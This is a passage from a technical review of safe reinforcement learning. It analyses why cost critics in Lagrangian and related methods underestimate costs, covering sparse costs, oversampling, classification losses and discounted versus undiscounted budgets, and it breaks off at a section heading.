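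Gao and colleagues studied on-policy methods, which don't use replay. They tested PID Lagrangian, from Stooke and colleagues, which sets lambda from the current excess cost, its running sum and its rate of change. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues (2017), which limits how far each update can move the policy and recalculates the weight on cost at each update instead of carrying over a lambda. They computed the true values by averaging 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Their experiments used navigation tasks and speed-limited running tasks, with a budget of 25, six seeds and ten million training steps. They describe the underestimation as consistent and significant for both methods across environments. Again, the evidence is a set of curves, with no table giving the size of the underestimation.

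In a third measurement, Li and colleagues compared critic outputs with recorded evaluation episodes on five navigation tasks, with ten seeds and a budget of 10. Early in training, the cost estimates were too low and the policies violated the constraint, both while collecting data and in tests. The error of their own method later converged to zero. They describe the four other off-policy methods in the comparison as over-conservative or unstable.

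That is the closest these studies come to reporting overestimation, but it is little evidence about plain critics, because all four methods raise their cost estimates on purpose, either by adding a margin for uncertainty or by training on the worst part of the cost distribution. The early underestimation is more surprising because the methods were designed to prevent it. Wu and colleagues saw something similar on the navigation task with buttons, where their deliberately high estimate did not exceed the true value at the start of training. Both groups attribute this to how rarely costs occur in such tasks.

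### Is minimisation really the cause?

The mathematics of minimisation bias is sound, but the measurements don't establish that this bias caused the errors. One reason for doubt is that lambda affects how strongly training pushes the policy toward actions with low cost estimates.

The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose ten actions are equally good in reward and in cost, and both critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the best combined score. On average, the cost estimate for that action is off by

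$$-1.54\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

At a lambda of 5, the error is −1.51, nearly the full minimisation bias. It shrinks to −1.09 at a lambda of 1 and −0.15 at 0.1. At zero it disappears, because the agent then chooses actions on reward alone and its cost estimates are right on average.

Minimisation bias is therefore self-limiting, because if low estimates bring lambda down, the bias weakens and the estimates recover. So this bias alone can't keep lambda at zero while the policy is over budget, the way the critic in the earlier example did by outputting half the true cost. Once lambda reached zero, the critic would drift back towards the true cost, its estimate would pass the budget, and lambda would rise again. Training would settle at a positive lambda with a lasting violation. A lambda that stays at zero through a long violation points to some other error in the critic.

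Gao and colleagues start lambda at 0.001 in their configuration of PID Lagrangian. In the simple case above, that would give a bias of about 0.0015, so minimisation can't explain a critic that is far too low from the first updates. The natural check would be to report the critic's error alongside lambda, but neither they nor Wu and colleagues do so.

The on-policy results are harder to explain. The critic in Gao and colleagues' published algorithm takes only the state as input and trains on returns from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so its correct output is an average over the actions the policy took. The Q-learning inequality does not apply because this procedure never takes a minimum over actions. The TD3 argument doesn't carry over directly either, since it concerns a policy that follows the slope of the critic with respect to the action, so something else may have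 lowered these estimates.

One candidate is the starting point. Costs are never negative, so a critic that starts near zero is too low wherever the policy incurs any cost. Gao and colleagues make a related remark in an appendix: in regions of high cost, a random initial estimate is likely to be below the true value. For an off-policy critic the initial error can last a while, because the targets come from a network that starts near zero as well. Take a gamma of 0.99 and a target network that moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update. Even if the critic fits its targets perfectly, an error shared by all states shrinks by only 0.005% per update, since

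$$1-0.005\times(1-0.99)=0.99995$$

After 20,000 updates, 37% of the error remains, and after 60,000, about 5%. This matches the early underestimation that Li and colleagues saw, but it can't explain an error late in a run of a million updates. On-policy critics that train on whole returns should lose the initial error sooner.

Lag is another possible cause. The critic learns from episodes of recent policies, and the policy has changed since. While a policy is becoming riskier, for instance as a robot learns to run faster, the critic therefore underestimates its cost. If the true cost rises by 0.02 between critic updates and each update closes a tenth of the gap, the critic ends up about 0.2 too low. If the cost falls at the same rate, the critic ends up about 0.2 too high. This overestimate resembles the overshoot in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*,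 where old samples overstated the current cost. Lag alone therefore cannot explain a critic that keeps underestimating through a long fall in cost.

A difference in scale could also make a critic appear to underestimate costs. Gao and colleagues normalise costs before training to keep training stable. If normalising shrinks the costs, the critic's estimates will look too low next to the original costs unless the comparison undoes the scaling.

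Experiments could distinguish these causes. If lambda is fixed at zero while the policy keeps learning, minimisation bias should vanish, but lag and the effect of the starting point should remain. If the policy is frozen while the critic keeps training, lag should vanish too. Until someone runs such tests, minimisation is a good explanation for off-policy methods, where the actor follows the gradient of a noisy critic, and a weaker one for on-policy methods.

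### Why the smaller of two critics is the wrong choice for cost

Reward critics tend to overestimate, and TD3 made it standard to counter this by training two reward critics and using the smaller of their estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the method underneath SAC-Lag, usually does the same. Reusing this code for the cost critic will make the underestimation worse, because the smaller estimate is more likely to be too low.

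The table shows how much worse, again assuming equal true costs and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the lowest cost estimate, and each entry is the average error of that estimate.

| Number of actions | One critic | Smaller of two critics | Larger of two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | −1.03 | +0.10 |
| 4 | −1.03 | −1.42 | −0.27 |
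| 10 | −1.54 | −1.87 | −0.67 |

With ten actions, taking the smaller of two critics' estimates means picking the lowest of twenty noisy numbers. Taking the larger estimate is the correct version of the TD3 rule for costs, but it slightly overcorrects the bias with two actions and leaves almost half of it with ten.

Gao and colleagues tested the reversed rule on two navigation tasks, with PID Lagrangian as the base method. Taking the larger of two cost critics reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to similarity between the two networks, which change slowly and so tend to make the same errors. Such similarity would weaken the rule, since two identical critics are no better than one. According to the table, though, some bias could remain even with fully independent critics.

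Other published algorithms also treat reward and cost differently. Wu and colleagues use the smaller of two critics for reward, both in the training target and in the actor update. For cost, they train four to six critics, each on its own target, and correct the estimate by adding a margin to the critics' average, never taking the minimum. Li and colleagues have each critic predict a range of possible returns, pool the predictions, and discard the highest ones for reward and the lowest ones for cost. They don't discard any on navigation tasks, because doing so can hinder learning when rewards and costs are rare.

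The same reversal appears in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed data set. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the critic's value for the policy's own actions with its value for the actions in the data. The training objective pushes this difference down for reward, which lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions, but the same term has a minus sign for cost, which raises them. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, also train their cost critic with pessimistic estimation. A pessimistic estimate is low for reward but high for cost, so a program that uses the reward's sign for both will err towards violations.

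Techniques for reducing critic bias may not be enough when the critic has poor information. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), agents learned from camera images, and the critic's bias was large enough to prevent them from learning safe policies, even with the techniques from the TD3 paper. The researchers attributed the bias to the limited view the images gave of the environment, off-policy data, and one-step targets. They ended up adjusting lambda with on-policy data.

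## Why are rare, yes-or-no costs hard for a critic to learn?

Most benchmark costs are yes-or-no events, like the speeding and hazard costs in Safety-Gymnasium. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that a navigation task there can have several kinds of violation, each of which adds 1 to the cost of a step where it occurs and 0 otherwise. A robot one centimetre from a hazard therefore incurs no cost, just like a robot on the far side of the room. The critic has to work out which earlier states were dangerous from the violations alone.

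As the policy becomes safer, it gives the critic fewer costly steps to learn from. In a 1,000-step episode, one step in 40 is costly at an episode cost of 25, but only one in 1,000 at an episode cost of 1. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the training data then drift towards safe samples and the safety predictor forgets failures it had learned to recognise. A replay buffer only delays this. Tetteh and Fleming's buffer holds 500,000 steps, so the last data from an unsafe early phase drop out 500 full-length episodes after the phase ends.

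### Correct on average, usually too low

Rare costs do not bias a critic downwards on average. Squared-error regression fits the mean of its targets, so if one transition in 1,000 has a cost of 1 and the network cannot tell the transitions apart, its best output is 0.001. With enough data, it will learn that value. Estimates from small samples are also correct when averaged over many samples.

The typical small sample is another matter. Take a batch of 256 transitions, a common size, at one cost per 1,000:

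$$P(\text{no cost in the batch})=0.999^{256}\approx 0.77$$

The estimated cost rate is zero in 77% of batches. In another 20%, which contain one costly transition, it is 0.0039, almost four times the true rate of 0.001. The remaining 3% give even higher estimates. No batch can give an estimate of 0.001, and the estimates are right on average only because the few high ones offset the many zeros.

Much of this noise washes out, though, because the critic's small learning rate makes it average over thousands of batches. The number of distinct costly events in the buffer matters more, because replaying an event adds no new information. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions, 100 of them with a cost. That is enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 10%, but the critic has to learn where the costs occur. If the transitions fall evenly into 100 equally dangerous regions of the state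 space, about 37 regions will contain no cost, 37 will contain one, and 26 will contain two or more.

The critic will rate the first 37 regions as perfectly safe, so the actor will steer towards them. This is the same minimisation bias, with the noise coming from rare events.

Training loss is barely higher when a critic ignores rare costs. In the example with indistinguishable transitions, a critic that outputs zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.001, compared with 0.000999 for the best possible constant. Anyone who monitors only the loss would think the first critic was good.

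### How a single violation reaches earlier states

When a costly transition enters the batch, one-step TD learning raises the estimate for that state and action only. The target for the step before it rises only after the target network has absorbed the change, and so on backwards. If the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update, each step back adds an average delay of 200 updates, even if the critic fits its targets perfectly. The estimate for a state 10 steps before the violation therefore takes about 2,000 updates to reflect it, and for a state 50 steps before, about 10,000. Generalisation between similar states shortens these delays in practice, but it also has drawbacks.

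The true cost can change abruptly at the edge of a hazard, and neural networks fit abrupt changes poorly when few data points mark them. They tend to learn a gradual change instead, so the estimate is too low just inside the hazard and too high just outside it. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared learned cost maps with the true map on a navigation task with a simulated car. A standard safety critic blurred the hazard boundaries more than the paper's own critic, which adjusts its caution to its uncertainty. The mean squared error of the map's slope was 0.58 for the standard critic and 0.10 for the new one. Average episode cost differed less, at 5.65 and 5.05, and that gap was well within the spread of either result. The experiment did not vary how rare the costs were, so it is unclear how much of the blurring comes from rarity.

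Some blurring may even help, because a cost map that is flat everywhere except at the hazard's edge gives the actor no slope to follow until it is too late. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports that, in offline reinforcement learning, a learned value that spread sparse costs onto neighbouring states kept the policy safe on all five velocity tasks. On each task, at least one of the exact alternatives, which included the true discounted cost return, violated the limit, with costs as high as 235 against a budget of 20. The method used these values to reweight stored transitions, not to drive a multiplier. A blurred critic can therefore guide the actor well and still give the dual update the wrong level of cost.

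### Why the errors don't cancel in the multiplier

Suppose the dual signal is right on average but lopsided as described above. The policy's true cost is 20 and the budget is 25. At each update, the signal is 0 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, a signal of 0 lowers lambda by 0.25 and a signal of 100 raises it by 0.75.

The policy is under budget, so an accurate signal would keep lambda at zero. The lopsided signal pushes it higher, because low readings have no effect when lambda is already at zero, while the next high reading raises it by the full amount. If the policy stays fixed, lambda averages 1.5 in the long run. The actor would therefore give up reward for safety it does not need, even though the signal is unbiased.

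A critic that has seen few costs may underestimate them for thousands of updates, which keeps lambda at zero. When its estimates finally rise, perhaps too high for a while, lambda increases and the policy becomes more cautious. The average cost over both phases might look acceptable even though the agent exceeded the cost limit in the first phase and stayed well below it in the second.

This process also limits itself, because costs stop being rare as the policy gets more dangerous. At an episode cost of 25, a batch of 256 transitions contains 6.4 costly ones on average, and only about one batch in 650 contains none. Batches with no costly transitions can therefore explain trouble at tight budgets or after a cautious phase, but not a policy that stays far above a budget of 25.

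### What the comparisons of sparse and dense costs found

Wu and colleagues use a deliberately high cost estimate, an upper confidence bound (UCB) equal to the mean of several critics' estimates plus k times their standard deviation. On the navigation task PointButton2, this estimate failed early on, which they blame on sparse costs. On Hopper, a velocity task for a one-legged robot, it was too high from the start, as they intended.

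This formula could greatly underestimate costs when they are sparse. Wu and colleagues' cost critics all have the same architecture and train on the same data, and differ only in their initial weights. If the data contain almost no costs, every critic learns to output roughly zero. Suppose four critics predict 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 where the true value is 2.5. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so the estimate, which is the mean plus k standard deviations, is 0.014 with k = 0.5 and 0.024 with k = 2. The critics agree because they all lack the same evidence, so their disagreement is a poor measure of what is missing. A larger ensemble has the same problem, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that more critics helped less on PointButton2 than on the harder CarButton2.

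Costs on PointButton2 may not be rare. On the easier PointButton1, the trained policies that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated averaged between 45 and 99 costs per 1,000-step episode, enough to give any batch plenty of examples. If sparsity is the right explanation, the problem is more likely that each arrangement of robot and obstacles has too few cost events.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) trained the same offline algorithm on sparse and dense versions of the same costs. They collected 5,000 episodes for each of two tasks, highway driving and reaching with a robot arm. In the sparse version, an unsafe episode has a single cost of 1 at the first unsafe step, where the recording ends. For the dense version, they trained a sequence model to predict from the opening part of an episode whether it would end in a violation.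 Each step's cost is the change in that prediction, plus a correction on the last step that keeps the episode's total the same as in the sparse version.

Dense costs cut the violation rate to about a fifth on the two tasks, with no statistically significant loss of reward. In maps of the learned critics, the sparse critic's value was close to zero everywhere except at the violation itself, even when the car was already dangerously close to traffic, while the dense critic's value rose gradually as the car approached. This difference may explain the lower violation rate. Because the total costs match, the multiplier receives the same average cost from the data in both versions, so the improvement must come mainly through the actor path.

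Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect. First, one label per episode is sparser than anything in the standard benchmarks. Second, Gelo and colleagues' proof that the two versions define the same problem uses undiscounted sums, but critics discount future costs. At a gamma of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37 from the start of the episode, but as 0.47 if it is spread evenly over steps 51 to 100. Part of the gain may therefore come from discounting the cost less, as well as from the critic learning it better.

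### Oversampling costly transitions

The most direct remedy is to put more costly transitions into each batch. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each critic batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest one-step cost. If the other three quarters come from the whole buffer, a costly transition appears 3.25 times as often as under uniform sampling, provided that no more than 10% of the buffer is costly. If fewer are, the rule has to fill up the top 10% with transitions that cost nothing, so it helps least where costs are rarest:

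| Episode cost | Costly steps | Batches of 256 with no cost, uniform sampling | Same, with oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.15% | almost none |
| 5 | 0.5% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 77% | 43% |

Oversampling can also push the estimate too high if the same state and action lead to a cost only some of the time, or if the network cannot tell two situations apart. Otherwise the target is the same however often it appears, so oversampling does not bias it. For example, if 2.5% of the steps in a buffer are costly and a manoeuvre incurs a cost 10% of the time, the critic would learn a rate of about 28% for that manoeuvre under the sampling rule above. In the worst case, where the network cannot tell any states apart, the estimate is 3.25 times too high. If that critic drove the dual update, lambda would hold the true cost at about 7.7 (25/3.25) instead of 25. A designer can remove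 this bias by scaling down the loss of each oversampled transition in proportion to the oversampling, which keeps the extra costly samples but restores the correct average.

An upward bias may help a critic that would otherwise underestimate costs, but the two errors won't necessarily cancel out. Oversampling is also not enough by itself, since Tetteh and Fleming's variants that used it still failed on navigation tasks with dense hazards.

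An older experiment suggests that how the targets are rebalanced also matters. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) limited the highest single-step cost in an episode instead of the total. Their critic's target is zero once the highest cost has occurred, so most targets are zero. They discarded zero targets at random until there were as many zero as non-zero targets, which gave higher rewards and costs near zero on a simulated drone task. Repeating the non-zero targets instead did not give promising results. Both methods change the average mix in the same way, so repetition probably did worse because the critic trained many times on the same few examples.

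Other methods keep unsafe transitions from being overwritten. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* stores safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers, so old failures stay available as the policy becomes safer. *Real-DRL* (2025) draws a larger share of each batch from a buffer of safety-critical cases when the physical system is close to its limits. However, old failures come from old policies, so sampling a fixed share of them will overstate the risk of a policy that has since learned to avoid them.

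### Classification losses

Since the cost is yes or no, the network can predict its probability and train with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Predicting the true probability minimizes both cross-entropy and squared error on average, but cross-entropy is much larger when a confident prediction is wrong. If the network predicts 0.001 and a violation occurs, the squared error is about 1 and the cross-entropy is 6.9. With the usual sigmoid output, squared error also produces only a tiny correction in this case, while cross-entropy produces one close to its maximum.

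Some classifiers also use focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples and so changes which prediction minimizes the loss. With the usual exponent of 2 and no other weighting, that prediction is about 0.31 when the true probability is 0.1, and about 0.07 when it is 0.001. These predictions still rank states correctly, which is enough for a warning system, but a dual update needs accurate probabilities.

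Classifying single steps also does not raise the estimated risk of earlier states. Gelo and colleagues included a single-step classifier with focal loss as a baseline, and it marked danger only near the violation, with estimates that decayed quickly further away. Predicting whether any violation will occur within the next H steps solves that problem, but the probability does not distinguish a state that leads to one cost from a state that leads to fifty, so it suits a rule against any violation better than a budget of 25.

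### Longer look-aheads and cost shaping

A critic can also train on several measured costs at once, before it falls back on its own prediction:

$$y=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}+\gamma^{n}\hat{Q}_c^{-}(s_{t+n},a')$$

With n = 20 and isolated costs at one per 1,000 steps, 2% of the targets contain a measured cost instead of 0.1%, and the share of batches with no measured cost drops from 77% to 0.6%. The cost signal also moves back 20 steps at a time, so it reaches a state 50 steps before the violation after about 400 updates instead of 10,000. The longest possible target covers the whole remaining episode. Zhao and colleagues point out that such targets are mostly non-zero in ordinary constrained tasks, because only the steps after the last cost have a target of zero. Rare costs are thus much less of a problem for a critic that trains on full returns. The drawback is that these targets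 include more chance variation and, with replayed data, the actions of older policies. If those policies were less safe, the estimate is too high.

Cost shaping replaces the yes-or-no signal with a graded one. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested this in *AutoCost* to eliminate violations altogether, which neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy Lagrangian method, had managed with the original cost, even with a budget of zero. Their graded cost equaled the distance by which the robot moved closer to the nearest hazard on each step, or zero if it moved away. With this cost, CPO soon reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended near zero violations with satisfactory reward. Their other hand-designed costs did not achieve both, so they used an evolutionary search to find an extra cost function. Policies trained with it reached zero violations in all their test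 environments, at a reward comparable to the baselines. Gao and colleagues also add an extra cost, near remembered unsafe states.

Unlike the comparison by Gelo and colleagues, this test changed the total cost as well as its density. The graded cost penalises safe approaches to a hazard too, so some of the improvement would have occurred even with a perfect critic. The two costs also have different units, so although a budget of zero means much the same for both, a budget of 25 costly steps has no equivalent in metres of approach. A designer who shapes the cost to help the critic learn therefore still needs the original cost to check the constraint.

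## What happens when a discounted critic is checked against an undiscounted budget?

A cost critic with no error can still move lambda the wrong way if the dual update compares its discounted predictions with an undiscounted budget. The mistake is easy to make on the tasks Tetteh and Fleming evaluate, where the budget of 25 applies to the undiscounted episode cost but the critics train on discounted targets.

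For the on-budget policy of the running example, which incurs a cost on 2.5% of its 1,000 steps, the discounted cost return from the first step is

$$0.025\sum_{t=0}^{999}0.99^{t}=0.025\times\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{0.01}\approx 2.5$$

A dual update that compares 2.5 with 25 keeps lowering lambda. The discounted return reaches 25 only when the policy incurs a cost on a quarter of its steps, or 250 times per episode. This is the factor error from earlier, with a factor of 0.1, so training would settle at ten times the budget. If the reward-only policy incurs fewer than 250 costs per episode, lambda stays at zero. The worst policy that Tetteh and Fleming tested on navigation tasks averaged 143 costs per episode, nearly six times the budget, which corresponds to a discounted return of only about 14.

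The gap is smaller in shorter episodes. Tetteh and Fleming mention a 2025 version of two navigation tasks, by McCarthy and colleagues, with 400 steps and a budget of 10. The on-budget cost rate is again 2.5%, but the factor is 0.25, so without conversion the cost would settle at about 41. There is no gap when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative, so their discounted sum is zero only if their undiscounted sum is also zero.

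### Converting the budget

The usual remedy is to shrink the budget to the critic's scale. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper that introduced the off-policy method CVPO, gives the formula. If every step of a T-step episode is equally likely to incur a cost, a policy on budget has an expected cost of d/T per step. Discounting and adding up these costs gives the converted budget:

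$$d_{\gamma}=\frac{d}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}=d\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

In the running example this is 2.5.

The formula works well when cost builds up at a steady rate. In the velocity tasks that Wu and colleagues use, the cost on each step is the robot's speed, so costs are almost even once the robot is up to speed. Costs in navigation tasks are less regular because they depend on where the hazards are. Tetteh and Fleming plotted how cost accumulated in 40 episodes of one policy per task. In the navigation episodes with the highest cost, it built up over a large part of the episode, not necessarily evenly but not all at one end either.

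The conversion can fail badly when costs are concentrated at one end of an episode. Suppose one robot starts in a crowded loading bay and incurs a cost of 1 on each of its first 25 steps, while another ends its route in the bay and incurs the same cost on each of its last 25. Both have an episode cost of 25, which is exactly on budget. Discounted from the first step, the total cost is 22.2 for the first robot and 0.001 for the second. With a converted budget of 2.5, the dual update would raise lambda for the first robot, needlessly sacrificing reward, and lower it for the second.

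Late costs can grow very large before this signal reacts. A robot could avoid all cost for 368 steps and then incur a cost of 1 on each of the remaining 632, and its discounted return from the first step would be 2.47. It would pass the converted check even though its total cost was 25 times the real budget.

### Which states the average covers

These numbers are predictions for the first step of an episode. A dual update that draws states from a replay buffer averages predictions from every stage of the episode instead, which changes the result. A cost at step k then contributes to the prediction at every step up to k, by an amount that shrinks with the distance. With steps counted from zero and T steps in the average, its total contribution is

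$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\gamma^{j}=\frac{1-\gamma^{k+1}}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

In the running example, this weight is 0.001 for a cost on the first step, 0.064 at step 100 and 0.099 at step 500. Later costs all have a weight of about 0.1, so the average is nearly proportional to the plain episode cost, except that early costs count for too little. The table compares the two signals for a critic that predicts only the costs before step 1,000. All three policies have an episode cost of 25, and the converted budget is 2.5.

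| Where the 25 costs fall | Prediction at the first step | Average prediction over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the episode | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| First 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| Last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

Averaging the signal over all steps reverses the errors. The robot with late costs is correctly judged to be on budget, but the robot with early costs passes too easily. It could incur a cost on each of its first 79 steps, for a total more than three times the budget, before the signal exceeded 2.5. When costs are evenly spread, the average is 10% too low, so the true cost would settle at about 28.

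CVPO's formula applies to the first step of an episode, but an off-policy algorithm usually compares the converted budget with the critic's estimates for a batch of replayed states, as Wu and colleagues do with their own converted budget. In long episodes the mismatch is small unless many costs come early.

On-policy theory discounts costs from the start of the episode. *CSPO* (2026) compares the limit with the discounted cost return plus a correction for the change of policy. The correction weights states by how often the policy visits them, with a factor of gamma for every step that has passed. At a gamma of 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of the total weight, and a cost of 1 on each of the last 500 steps of a 1,000-step episode would add only 0.65 to the discounted cost return. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint exactly while its behaviour in the second half of the episode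 is almost unconstrained.

### Time limits and early endings

When an episode ends, the TD target can either keep or drop the prediction for the next state. Tetteh and Fleming's implementation drops it after a true termination, such as a robot falling over, but keeps it at a time limit because the clock is usually not part of the state. A robot running normally is in the same situation at step 1,000 as at step 500, and only the experimenter's schedule stops it.

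The critic then estimates costs as though the episode went on forever. For an evenly spread cost of 2.5% per step, the prediction is 2.5 at every step, so it no longer matters which states the average covers. The matching conversion is

$$d_{\gamma}=\frac{d}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

without the factor of 1 − γ^T. At 1,000 steps that factor is almost exactly 1, but in short episodes it matters. Take an episode of 100 steps with a budget of 2.5, which is the same cost rate. CVPO's formula gives a converted budget of 1.58. If the critic predicts past the time limit, its output for an on-budget policy is 2.5, and the dual update pushes the true cost down to about 1.6, well below what the constraint requires.

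If the algorithm removes the prediction at the time limit, CVPO's formula is exact for the first step. But an on-budget policy's prediction averages only 0.93 over all steps, so the true cost settles at about 4.3. The same budget and conversion can produce a policy that is 37% under budget or 70% over it, depending on two implementation choices that papers often don't report. These choices matter more in the CVPO experiments, which used shorter time limits than the original tasks.

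Removing the prediction at the time limit has another drawback if the state doesn't include the time step. The same state may occur at step 10, with nearly all of the episode left, and at step 990. The true remaining costs differ, but the network outputs the same value for both, so it learns a value in between.

Early endings also break the conversion, because the formula uses the full length T. A robot that incurs 25 costs at an even rate and falls at step 50 has an episode cost of 25, but its discounted cost return from the first step is 19.7, nearly eight times the converted budget. A fall also prevents any further cost. If lambda is so high that the expected penalty for future costs exceeds the expected future reward, falling improves the actor's objective. With a reward of 1 per step and a cost on 2.5% of steps, the threshold is a lambda of 40. Converting the budget doesn't remove this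 incentive, which also exists with undiscounted costs because shorter episodes contain fewer of them.

### What the published methods compare

The CVPO paper uses the converted budget, with a gamma of 0.99, both as a constraint in its own policy update and to compute the multipliers of the Lagrangian methods it compares against. The budget for those baselines is therefore on the critic's scale if costs are spread evenly, as the conversion assumes.

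Wu and colleagues also use a gamma of 0.99, and their multiplier update subtracts d from the critic's average prediction over a replay batch. Their paper does not explain how to convert an episode budget to the discounted scale. The d in their experiments was probably a converted budget, though, because on their two example tasks the training cost moved closer to the constraint threshold while the critic's estimate approached the true discounted return. If d had been the plain episode budget, an accurate critic would have let the cost rise to several times the threshold. Anyone who implements the method from the paper and sets d to the benchmark's 25 would probably find that lambda stays at zero.

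The same confusion can distort a measurement of critic bias. If a critic perfectly predicts a discounted return of 2.5, subtracting the undiscounted episode cost of 25 from its prediction, instead of the discounted return, would make the prediction look like a severe underestimate.

Li and colleagues also use the limit to divide state-action pairs into safe ones, with a discounted cost return of at most d, and unsafe ones. With a discounted threshold, this division depends on only about the next few hundred steps. It also ignores costs already incurred in the episode, so a pair gets the same label whether the agent has used none of its budget or all of it.

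### The actor still discounts

Converting the budget corrects only the dual update. The same is true of averaging undiscounted episode costs for the dual signal, as was done for the camera-image agents described earlier. The actor still follows the gradient of a discounted critic. Delaying a cost by 100 steps lowers the critic's prediction for it by 63%, but the episode cost stays the same unless the delay pushes the cost past the time limit.

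Discounting does little harm for costs that the robot can avoid at short range. The actor also trains on states just before the cost, where the critic counts it almost in full, so the policy still learns to brake or turn away. The harm comes from early actions that commit the robot to a cost much later.

Suppose a robot must choose between two routes at the start. The near route crosses a small hazard after 10 steps and incurs a total cost of 5. The far route crosses a larger hazard after 300 steps and incurs a total cost of 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect critic predicts a discounted cost of 4.4 for the near route and 0.7 for the far one, so it ranks the far route as safer even though its total cost is higher.

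When the dual signal is accurate, a policy with a total episode cost of 26 on the near route is slightly over budget, so lambda rises. If the near route earns one more unit of reward than the far route, the actor switches to the far route when lambda passes about 0.27. The episode cost then jumps to 36, and lambda rises further, which strengthens the preference for the far route. The policy can get back to the budget of 25 only by giving up reward elsewhere. This is the wrong-sign error described earlier, but here discounting causes it even though the critic is trained without error.

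Tetteh and Fleming tested a combination of this kind. They kept the ordinary discounted critic for the actor, but updated lambda using the worst costs among the ten most recently completed episodes. On navigation tasks, stronger penalties reduced the reward to almost nothing, while the worst tenth of episodes still went far over the budget. They do not isolate the cause, and dense hazards on the way to the goal might be enough to explain the result. The cost curves mentioned above don't suggest that their policies postponed costs to the end of the episode, but those curves come from a method with a fixed lambda. To check whether trained policies defer their costs, an experimenter could plot cost against step number at two values of gamma.

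On-policy methods that use generalised advantage estimation discount distant costs even more heavily.

### A higher discount for cost

The simplest way to shrink the gap is to raise gamma for the cost critic alone. Cost and reward can have different discounts, but Li and colleagues define a single one for both, and Tetteh and Fleming use 0.99 for both although their settings are separate.

At a gamma of 0.999, the on-budget policy has a discounted return of 15.8 from the first step. If the designer forgets to convert the budget, the cost settles at about 40, compared with 250 at a gamma of 0.99. With the budget converted to 15.8, the robot with early costs has a return of 24.7 and the robot with late costs has a return of 9.3. Both robots are exactly on budget, but the first is still above the threshold and the second below it. Their returns now differ by a factor of 2.7, down from about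 18,000 at 0.99. The critic also ranks the two routes correctly, with 4.9 for the near one and 11.0 for the far one.

Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 adds noise and slows learning. If costs on different steps are independent, the standard deviation of the on-budget policy's discounted return rises from about 1.1 to 3.2. Relative to the average return, it falls from 44% to 21%, which helps the dual signal. But the actor depends on the difference in return between two actions. If an action's effects last only a few dozen steps, that difference hardly grows with gamma while the noise roughly triples, so the critic needs almost nine times as much data to estimate the difference equally well.

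The critic's initial error also lasts longer at a gamma of 0.999, taking 200,000 updates to shrink to 37% of its original size, compared with 20,000 in the earlier calculation. That is a fifth of a million-update run, and during that time a critic that started too low would keep lambda too low.

### Finite-horizon and average-cost critics

A critic can also work without discounting. If the state includes the time left, the critic can predict the plain sum of costs until the end of the episode. Its prediction at the first step is then the expected episode cost, which the designer can compare directly with the budget of 25. This comparison is correct for both policies with 25 bunched costs. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines the constraint this way, as a plain sum over a fixed number of steps.

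But the prediction now depends strongly on the step. Halfway through an episode with evenly spread costs, a cost of only 12.5 remains, and the average prediction over all steps is also about 12.5. A dual update that averages over replayed states would therefore let the episode cost settle at twice the budget. To avoid this, the designer has to use only first-step states or add the cost already incurred in the episode to each prediction. One-step TD learning is also slow over such distances. At the average delay of 200 updates per step worked out earlier, a cost on the last step takes about 200,000 updates to reach the first step's prediction. On-policy methods that train on whole episodes don't have this delay.

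Average-cost methods replace the episode total with a rate. A budget of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes a limit of 0.025 per step, and the algorithm keeps a running estimate ρ of the policy's average cost per step. The critic then learns how much more or less cost than average will follow from a state and action:

$$y=c-\rho+\hat{Q}_c^{-}(s',a')$$

Subtracting the average cost per step, ρ, from each cost keeps the sum from growing without limit, so the critic's target needs no discount and every cost counts the same wherever it falls in the episode. The dual update compares ρ with the per-step budget of 0.025. Because ρ comes from measured costs, a constant error in the critic's values can't affect the Lagrange multiplier.

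This formulation suits tasks that run indefinitely, such as managing a power grid. In an episodic task, the designer can treat the reset as one more transition. The rate limit is then equivalent to the episode budget if all episodes have the same length, but not if some end early. A robot that incurs 5 costs and falls at step 100 has a cost rate of 0.05, twice the limit, but an episode cost far below the budget of 25. If the designer cares about cost per episode, lambda would penalize short episodes needlessly. The critic's predictions also still depend on the distant future, so the noise that comes with a higher gamma remains.

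### Adding the remaining budget to the state

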